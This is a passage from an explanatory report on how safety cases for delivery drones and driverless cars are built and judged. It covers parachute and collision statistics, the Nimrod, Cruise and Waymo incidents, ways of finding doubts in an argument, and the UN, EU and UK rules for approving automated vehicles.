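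The second accident undercut the part of the argument that multiplies a failure rate by the effect of a parachute. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) now says that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and make the parachute less effective. That rule would not have identified the weak parachute line, because the parachute's failure was separate from whatever caused the loss of control.

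Only repeated deployments can find such a fault or put an upper bound on how often it happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a parachute works at least 90 per cent of the time, a developer needs 29 successful deployments in a row. Showing that it works at least 99 per cent of the time, with the same confidence, takes 299. The parachute also has to slow the drone enough. If it opens 95 per cent of the time and prevents 95 per cent of deaths when it does, it reduces deaths by 90.25 per cent overall, which is barely enough for the single point in SORA.

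Matternet later received a level III approval to fly over central Berlin in 2023. Matternet's *OUR SYSTEM — REGULATORY APPROVALS* calls it the first for the centre of a major European city. Under SORA's current table, a city centre with more than 5,000 people per square kilometre puts even a 1-metre drone in ground risk class 6 or higher. Level III allows at most class 4, so roofs, parachutes and other mitigations have to reduce the risk at least a hundredfold. A reviewer should therefore want most of the evidence for such a flight to concern the mitigations, since the drone itself may lose control once in 1,000 hours.

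### Can the drone avoid other aircraft?

A pilot on the ground can watch for aircraft near a drone within sight. Beyond that, the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, and developers can't test one by waiting for real near collisions, which are too rare and too dangerous. They use simulation, and summarise the result as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system / chance without it

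Aviation engineers usually define a near collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose a developer simulates a million encounters, and 20,000 end in a near collision when the drone doesn't react. With the system switched on, 3,000 of these still happen, and the system's own manoeuvres cause 1,000 new ones. The risk ratio is (3,000 + 1,000)/20,000 = 0.2.

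Simulations should include harmless encounters as well as dangerous ones because the system can create new dangers, such as the 1,000 new near collisions. Waymo's reconstruction included only fatal crashes, so it could count crashes that its software would prevent but not new ones that it would cause.

The best-developed example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA sponsored as a successor to the system on airliners. One version is for large drones and another is for small ones. The designers calculated in advance the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions and speeds, then tested the system on very large sets of simulated encounters. They generated these encounters from statistical models of how aircraft fly, fitted to radar recordings, and could use importance sampling to concentrate on the dangerous ones.

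With so many runs, chance error is small, under 2 per cent in the example above. Uncertainty in the encounter model matters more. Ground radar detects little at low altitude, where delivery drones meet helicopters and crop-spraying aircraft, so the model is least certain where small drones fly.

A risk ratio also has to be combined with the rate of encounters. If a drone has one encounter per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these would end in a collision without avoidance, it needs a ratio of 0.1 to reach SORA's target of one collision per 10 million hours. SORA's maximum ratio is 0.1 in its busiest class of airspace, 0.33 in class c and 0.66 in class b. At 0.66, the parcel company's system has to prevent only about a third of near collisions, so meeting the target also depends on the claim that the airspace is nearly empty.

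A drone's ability to detect other aircraft limits how low its risk ratio can go. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, but some small ones don't, and the drone has to find those with cameras, radar or microphones. If it detects only 70 per cent of them in time, its risk ratio for such aircraft can't fall below 0.3, however good its manoeuvres are.

### What Zipline's miles can prove

Zipline, an American company, has delivered blood and medicines in Rwanda since 2016 and has expanded to other countries, including the United States. Its original fixed-wing drone has duplicates of critical parts, a parachute for the whole aircraft and microphones that listen for other aircraft. The company reports more than 100 million miles of commercial flight, or roughly 1.7 million hours at about 60 mph.

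If no bystander has died in that time, the Poisson upper bound on the death rate is 1.8 per million hours, which is too high to show that Zipline meets SORA's target of one. Showing that would take about 180 million miles without a death. Much of the flying was also over thinly populated countryside, so it is weaker evidence about safety over American suburbs.

A record without injuries is even weaker evidence of how often the drones go out of control. At level IV, SORA would allow about 170 losses of control in 1.7 million hours. If 3-metre drones without parachutes fell 170 times over an area with 200 people per square kilometre, they would be expected to hit about 2 people. With parachutes that cut the risk by 90 per cent, the expected number would be 0.2. A company could therefore have had well over a hundred parachute landings and truthfully report no injuries. To judge the drone, a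 reviewer needs the number of unplanned landings, including those in which the parachute worked, along with the hours flown and the population beneath the routes.

### The rules in December 2026

American companies still rely on exemptions, waivers and individual certificates for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's Part 108 rule is meant to make such flights routine. The proposal, published in August 2025, would let manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted standards. Many drones would then not need type certificates like the M2's. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the agency missed the deadline and that on 8 December the rule was still with the government's regulatory review office, which had received it on 10 July.

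The main dispute is over who gives way. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not.

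The two versions differ in who has to supply evidence for the safety case. Under AOPA's, the drone's developer has to show that its sensors can detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. The FAA's version relies on pilots noticing a drone perhaps a metre across in time to turn away, and a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. The FAA reopened the proposal for comments on this subject in January 2026.

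Europe already has a general method, SORA 2.5, which EASA adopted in September 2025 and national authorities use to authorise operations. At level III, the drone's designer can declare compliance with many of the technical objectives. At level IV, EASA verifies the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. Companies with a special operator certificate may approve some of their own flights, and Matternet has been seeking such a certificate.

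### Drones and cars compared

Drone developers can measure their most important failure rate in weeks, and can lower the risk of the remaining failures by choosing a different route. They also work to a published target, so an outsider who knows a drone's size, route and rate of loss of control can repeat the risk calculation and dispute the result. Outsiders can't do this for Waymo because the targets in its release process are unpublished.

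Developers of self-driving vehicles have a better human record to compare themselves with than drone developers do. Millions of people drive on the same streets and police reports record their crashes, but no comparable population of human pilots delivers parcels at 400 feet. SORA's target also counts only deaths among people not involved in the flight, so a drone could injure bystanders often without breaching it.

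The target of one death per million hours is less strict than it sounds. It is ten times the EU's indicative rate for automated vehicles. For a drone flying at 56 mph, it equals 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the 1.09 on American roads that RAND used in its calculation. Unlike the road figure, which includes people inside the vehicles, the drone figure covers only bystanders. A fair comparison would use deaths per parcel delivered, because a delivery van carries many parcels on one trip but takes a longer route. To make that comparison possible, drone companies would have to publish their flight hours, routes and unplanned landings.

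## How do safety cases go wrong, and how can a reviewer tell?

In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). His Nimrod Review of 2009 concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

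The people who produced the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Even a perfect 30-year record would have been weak evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, such a record gives only a 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent, chance of another ten years without a loss. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is optimistic for an ageing aircraft.

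In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, neglect of the effects of age, and audits that examined only the process. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because they should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

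### Does writing a safety case invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even a careful engineer who is asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

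This bias can mislead even when all the evidence is accurate. Suppose the robotaxi company analyses its test data in ten ways, and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting its claim. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one will support a false claim is about 40 per cent. An author who includes only that one has written nothing untrue, but a reader will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

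Ibrahim Habli and his colleagues Alexander and Hawkins at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases is done, wrote in 2020 that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They also point out that the question of whether safety cases are worth their cost applies to any safety activity.

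Another reply is that bias doesn't depend on the format. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, a safety engineer reports that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment to aviation regulators and in safety-case proceedings, and that he sees no systematic bias in the safety-case proceedings. He sees bias where a standard lets developers rely on earlier use of their software with little more than adequate documentation. This is one engineer's experience, but it fits the Nimrod, whose 30 years of service had a similar effect. A developer that complies with a checklist also wants to pass, but a safety case at least states the reasoning, so a hostile reader can challenge it.

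There is little evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer. Sujan and colleagues (2016) compared their use across industries and cite studies that found no good evidence that they work as a tool for regulators. Major accidents are rare, which makes any effect hard to measure. If an industry had 10 in one decade and would normally expect 10 in the next, chance alone would produce 5 or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. A fall from 10 to 5 after the industry adopted safety cases would therefore be weak evidence that they helped, especially as its equipment and training would probably have changed too. The value of a safety case also depends on the regulatory culture around it, which *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the common criticisms. A study might find no benefit only because nobody had read the documents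 critically.

Individual failures are more informative, because they show which part of an argument gave way. Two well-documented ones involve driverless cars.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, its car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

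Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent identified three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and determined its position incorrectly. It classified the impact as a side collision, so it continued driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

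Pulling over is usually the right response to a side collision, because a car that stays in the lane may cause another crash. The claim that pulling over reduces risk after a collision failed because it assumes that nobody is under the car or touching it. That assumption is most likely to be false when the car has just hit a pedestrian. Cruise wrote in its filing that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The person's position therefore made them hard to detect and also made it dangerous for the car to move.

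The argument was therefore weak in its hazard list and in an assumption behind the safe stop. Either Cruise's engineers had not listed a person under the car after a collision as a hazard of pulling over, or they had trusted the sensors to rule it out. More road miles would have been a poor way to find this gap because the sequence of events is rare. If somebody had thought of the scenario, a track test with a dummy under the bumper would have exposed the gap in an afternoon.

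Cruise then failed to be candid with officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to Cruise, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, according to programmer Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report.

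The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to play the full video instead of describing the dragging aloud, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the leaders intended to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report on the crash.

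After the robotaxi incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A regulator that learns of one omission has to doubt every other record the company has supplied, including those that support true claims.

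Neither outside report assesses Cruise's safety processes as a whole, which is what a safety reviewer would most want. Quinn Emanuel left those processes to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent examined the cause of one crash. Cruise's recall also dealt only with what its cars did after a collision. But NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether the cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars moving towards people on crossings.

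### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were obstructing a priority vehicle, such as a bus. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on.

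Each component did roughly what its designers intended, but the combination broke the law. This was a failure of test coverage, because Waymo's pre-release tests did not reveal how a change to its prediction software affected a rule about school buses. The failure resembles the unrecorded dependencies described earlier.

Waymo's monitoring recorded an early case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Engineers identified the pattern in October, and the company decided on 30 October to issue a fix. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and judged that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

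The Austin school district then checked footage from its own bus cameras. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, a district police officer told Fox 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), but the cameras had recorded a series of violations. By 20 November the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Austin ISD (2025) complained that five of the 19 had happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

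Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined to suspend service during school travel hours and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

An outsider can't check that comparison without knowing how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses, and the recall report doesn't include that figure. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, which would be perhaps 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars had 24 by mid-January, about 0.7 per cent of that. They therefore did no worse than human drivers over that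 period only if they made up at least 0.7 per cent of the vehicles that met the district's stopped buses, which seems a large share for part of a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo's claim was about the updated software, but nobody can test that claim without the same missing figure.

### Did the fix work?

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. The district's count of violations rose from 19 in its letter of 20 November to 24 by mid-January. That is five violations in roughly five weeks of term, or about one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. If the rate had not changed, the probability of five or fewer violations in that time would have been about a quarter.

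At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. The NTSB found that five human drivers also passed the bus. No crash occurred.

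The software fix could not have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's argument relied on remote staff to resolve the car's uncertainty correctly. TÜV SÜD had already audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, which shows that a review of training and practice is weak evidence of how often staff give wrong answers.

The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

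In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This disproves any claim that the recall ended the violations, but it doesn't show that their rate stayed the same, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete and the period after the fix was much longer. The number of incidents would help to show whether the rate changed, but NHTSA marked it as confidential in its public document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

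Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes about 20 weeks of school. If every violation in Austin led to a citation, zero citations in that time would support a violation rate there of at most 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. But the district had counted 19 violations when Waymo knew of 12 related citations, so citations can't be treated as a count of violations. The later improvements may well have worked, even though the recall did not.

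None of this affected Waymo's crash rate, because no car hit anyone. A reviewer who judged the company only by injuries per million miles would have missed the problem.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe can be built into the safety case itself. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby, requires a safety case's authors to search for reasons to doubt its claims, called defeaters, and record them alongside the claims they threaten. The authors must then refute each defeater with argument and evidence, change the system or the claim, or list the defeater as a residual doubt for the decision-maker to accept or reject. A case is ready when nobody can think of a credible new doubt that would change the decision.

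The table applies this to the two road cases. A reviewer could have raised any of these doubts without knowing that an incident would follow.

| Claim | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling over after a collision reduces risk | Someone may be under the car | A rule that the car stays still until it has located everyone it was tracking before the impact |
| The cars remain stopped for school buses | Another driving rule may override this one | Tests of both rules together, repeated for every release |
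| Remote staff resolve the car's uncertainty | Staff may give a wrong answer | Their error rate on recorded scenes with known answers |
| The update fixed the violations | They may have more than one cause | An identified cause for every violation, including later ones |

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The relevant ratio is

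P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a developer tests a fix by driving up to a stopped school bus 60 times, and the car waits correctly every time. This result is certain if the fix works, but it also has a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) if the car still fails once in 100 encounters. The result is only 1.8 times as likely with a working fix, so the test barely distinguishes it from a faulty one. Raising that ratio to 20 would take about 300 successes in a row. Asking what the test would have shown if the claim were false directly counters confirmation bias, because it makes an author consider that the product may be unsafe.

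The results of a search for defeaters still depend on who does it. The designers know the system best but share the assumptions that went into it, while outsiders share fewer of those assumptions but may not know enough to find the mistakes. Haddon-Cave's list of faults included both routine outsourcing to industry and a lack of input from operators. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who develop the methods, which helps, but a developer could go further by paying a separate team only to break the argument and having it report to the people who approve the release. If that team has raised no serious doubt after months of work on a new vehicle, a reviewer should question whether the team's search was adequate before trusting the vehicle.

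The reviewer can also read the record of past doubts, or defeaters. If every defeater turned out to be unfounded and none led to a change in the car or the claim, the people who wrote the safety case probably began with the conclusion. The reviewer can then pick one incident and compare the raw video and logs with the developer's written account, as Cruise's regulators had to do only after the fact.

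### Turning a claim into an alarm

Reviews miss some false assumptions, so the developer also needs measurements that reveal them in service. These measurements, called safety performance indicators, are most useful when each is tied to one claim and has a threshold at which the company has to act.

Suppose the robotaxi company claims that its taxis illegally pass a stopped school bus in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The fleet has 1,000 encounters a week, so at the claimed limit it would average 0.4 violations every four weeks. The company decides to investigate the cause of every violation, and to keep its taxis away from school bus routes if three violations occur within four weeks.

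A fleet exactly at the limit has a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching three violations in one such period, and about a 7 per cent chance over the nine periods of a school year, so false alarms would be rare. If an update raised the rate to 1.5 violations a week, the rate in Austin, the third violation would occur after two weeks on average. Waymo took more than five weeks after its first known event to decide to issue a fix, and another two and a half weeks to finish installing it. With a trigger of two violations, the company would react after about nine days, but the chance of a false alarm during the school year would rise to 44 per cent.

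The trigger works only if the company detects the violations. If a car's software wrongly treats passing a bus as permitted, it will probably not log the manoeuvre as an error, so the company needs a second source, such as the cameras on the buses. Suppose the company detects 12 violations itself, the cameras record 20, and 8 appear in both lists. The company then detected 8 of the 20 violations on camera, or 40 per cent. If it detects the same share of all violations, the true total is 12/0.4 = 30, of which 6 appear in neither list. This estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same events.

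An indicator for the Cruise failure would have to work without waiting for injuries. The company could count how often, in simulation and in service, a car moves after a collision while someone it had been tracking is unaccounted for. A single such event should trigger the indicator, because it would prove that the assumption behind the safe stop can fail, however low the fleet's crash rate is.

### Can one number sum up the argument?

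A decision-maker with several hundred claims to consider might prefer a single figure, such as 93 per cent confidence that the top claim is true. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, an assessor assigns a degree of belief to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these up the tree of claims to the top one. Some methods use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes ignorance from disbelief.

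Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Supporters usually presented one example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method in an experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods can also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

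Two simple rules, much cruder than the published methods, illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a safety case has 200 essential claims, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure of each. If the assessor treats the doubts as independent and multiplies the probabilities, confidence in the whole case is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. An author could raise that figure by merging claims into fewer, vaguer ones, so a less careful argument can score higher. If the assessor averages the probabilities instead, confidence is 99 per cent, but it would still be 98.5 per cent if one of the claims, perhaps that the brakes work, were known to be false.

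A more sophisticated formula can avoid both mistakes and still miss anything the safety case omits. If Cruise's engineers had never considered that a car might pull over with a person underneath it, the tree would have contained no claim about that situation, so doubt about it could not have lowered the total. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, so they would presumably have entered high numbers.

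This criticism applies to some probabilities in a safety case more than others. An upper bound on a crash rate comes from counted events and stated assumptions, and later driving can prove it wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference also starts from a judgement, but it shows how much of the conclusion depends on that judgement. Nobody can observe whether a company was right to be 93 per cent confident in an entire argument, because the company launches each release only once.

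Bloomfield and Rushby allow numerical estimates of confidence, but only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and dealt with the defeaters. The numbers are then more useful for comparing parts of the argument than for approving the whole. If lowering the assessor's confidence in the remote staff from 95 to 80 per cent would change the release decision, but the same reduction for the brake tests would not, the company should use its next month of testing on the remote staff.

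## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

Suppose the robotaxi company has finished its safety case. In Germany or Japan, an approval authority would have to examine the evidence before the taxis could carry passengers. Under American federal law, the company could start as soon as its own managers were satisfied, although California and some other states would first require a permit.

| Rules | What the developer must show | Who examines it before launch | What follows |
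|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Sound safety management, a safety case and credible tests | One country's approval authority | The developer monitors its vehicles and reports to authorities |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Much the same, with numbers for some manoeuvres | An approval authority, which also runs tests | The developer reports data from use |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car drives safely and legally to an acceptable standard | The transport secretary | The government monitors and can suspend |
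| US federal law | The vehicle meets federal standards, none of which covers automated driving | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | Enough for a permit at each stage | Two state agencies | Either agency can suspend its permit |

### What the United Nations rules ask for

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two closely related sets of rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. Carmakers had feared that vehicles developed for one market would be shut out of others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

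UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that the United States, China and Canada have also joined. The GTR is a template that has no force until a country writes it into its own law. Each member should start that process after the vote, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

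No manufacturer can have an approval under Regulation No. 185 yet, because the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the rules were expected to take effect within about a month.

If the robotaxi company applied for one, the authority would start with its safety management system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this system must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to service, and include regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists what an assessor should look for in the company's safety policy:

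- its principles and objectives
- a recognition of the risks of automated driving
- the organisation's structure for managing safety
- evidence of commitment to safety
- ways of involving staff in a safety culture

An assessor can easily check that a document contains all five, but it is much harder to tell whether managers act on it. A company with the "us versus them" attitude that lawyers found at Cruise could still write a policy that covers all five.

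The next step is the safety case, which must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Someone independent must review it, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the text doesn't specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a case that turns out to be wrong. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, an arrangement Waymo already has.

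The authority also assesses the company's simulations and tests. The engineering society SAE has proposed that the guidance cover collisions during road tests by the manufacturer or the authority. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem (GlobalAutoRegs has a summary).

This proposal leaves open how much new evidence the robotaxi company needs after a software fix. Suppose one of its taxis has an injury crash after 2 million miles, and engineers fix the fault. Under the guidance, one assessor could accept a simulation and a track test as evidence that the fix works, while another could ask for a new run of 3 million miles because the software has changed.

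### What can a confirmation test confirm?

Authorities may run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The Alliance complains that the GTR makes these tests optional for each country and doesn't define the scenarios precisely, so the tests may duplicate work the manufacturer has already done.

The authority's own tests would be too few to establish a failure rate, but they can help an assessor check whether the company has reported its evidence honestly and whether its simulator is accurate. Suppose the company predicts that its taxi will stop 3 metres short of a dummy, and on the authority's track it stops 1 metre short. The taxi has passed, but the assessor now has a reason to doubt thousands of simulated results. For this check to work, the authority has to get the company's predictions before testing and choose scenarios that the company didn't suggest.

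Some of the UN requirements are specific enough to test directly. For example, the Alliance quotes the GTR as requiring a vehicle to respond to a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". A car that followed this rule would not have pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, as Cruise's did. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. That is a reasonable concern on a fast road, but it's a reason to write a better rule about when the car may move, which an assessor could also test.

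### Reporting after approval

Manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical events, report other significant events within a short time, and send regular reports on broader trends. They must also fit a recorder that stores safety-related data from the automated driving system (ADS).

The Alliance thinks the thresholds for reporting are too low. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. A crash counts if the vehicle has to be towed, even though minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car. The Alliance prefers the thresholds NHTSA already uses. Low thresholds do less harm if each report records the event's severity, because analysts can then leave out trivial events, whereas they can't recover events that nobody reported.

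Consumer Reports is more concerned about what American crash reports leave out. It wants each report to record whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether an important part had failed, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the miles they drive with the ADS engaged, a figure that is missing for Tesla's fleet. NHTSA is seeking approval to extend its crash reporting, with changes (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

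Authorities could also ask for data on warning signs that appear before a crash. The European Commission tested some of these on records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. That is promising, but crashes are so rare that even a good indicator would produce many false alarms for each correct one. The indicator would also need a separate test on automated cars, which fail in different ways from human drivers.

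### No pass mark

The UN rules set no numerical limit on crashes and no minimum amount of testing. Sidley notes that the GTR sets general performance requirements but no objective, quantitative ones. The guidance can't add such limits, because it is meant to explain the rules "without introducing new obligations", in the words of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum received a version of the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

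Assessors may also struggle to match their instructions to the requirements. In September 2026, the British government listed inconsistencies between Regulation No. 185's requirements for manufacturers and its section on assessing compliance. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The government asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it.

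Without a pass mark, two competent assessors can reach different decisions about the same taxis. Suppose both accept the company's limit of 1 injury crash per million miles, but one requires 95 per cent confidence that the taxis meet it and the other requires 80 per cent. The first will ask for 3.0 million miles without an injury crash and the second for 1.6 million. A fleet with a true rate of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, which should fail, has a 1 per cent chance of passing the first test and a 9 per cent chance of passing the second.

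Because of mutual recognition, this difference also affects other countries. The company needs only one approval, which the other countries will have to accept, so it has a reason to apply to the less demanding authority. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A country that accepts an approval may therefore have nobody able to judge the safety case for a car on its roads.

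To address these problems, governments have set up workshops to compare how they interpret the rules, and they plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations around the world, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but described them as the start of a developing framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

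### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's rules already apply, and they give an assessor more to measure against. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, they set the parameters of traffic scenarios for manufacturers and authorities, and the criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and test results. They also contain the formula for vehicles that cut in and the indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours, both described earlier.

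A claim with a numerical limit is precise but can still be hard to prove. To support the EU's figure with driving data alone, the robotaxi company would need 30 million hours without a death. At 20 mph that is 600 million miles, or 120 years for its 100 taxis. The company would therefore have to rely on simulation, component tests and argument as well. The assessor would have to judge whether these were good enough, because the EU specifies the limit but not how much evidence is needed to show that it has been met.

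In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the general test that a car must be able to drive itself to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary decides whether a car meets this test, guided by the statement of safety principles on which the government consulted in June 2026. The principles require cars to match careful and competent drivers, and they must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

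These two aims could conflict. A car might drive as well as a careful human but attract so many extra trips that total injuries rise. An authority that assessed only the car's driving would approve it, so somebody also has to examine its effect on traffic.

Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false information about safety or withholds information relevant to safety, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. These powers would have been useful in a case like Cruise's, but they don't help an official who has accurate evidence and can't tell whether it is enough.

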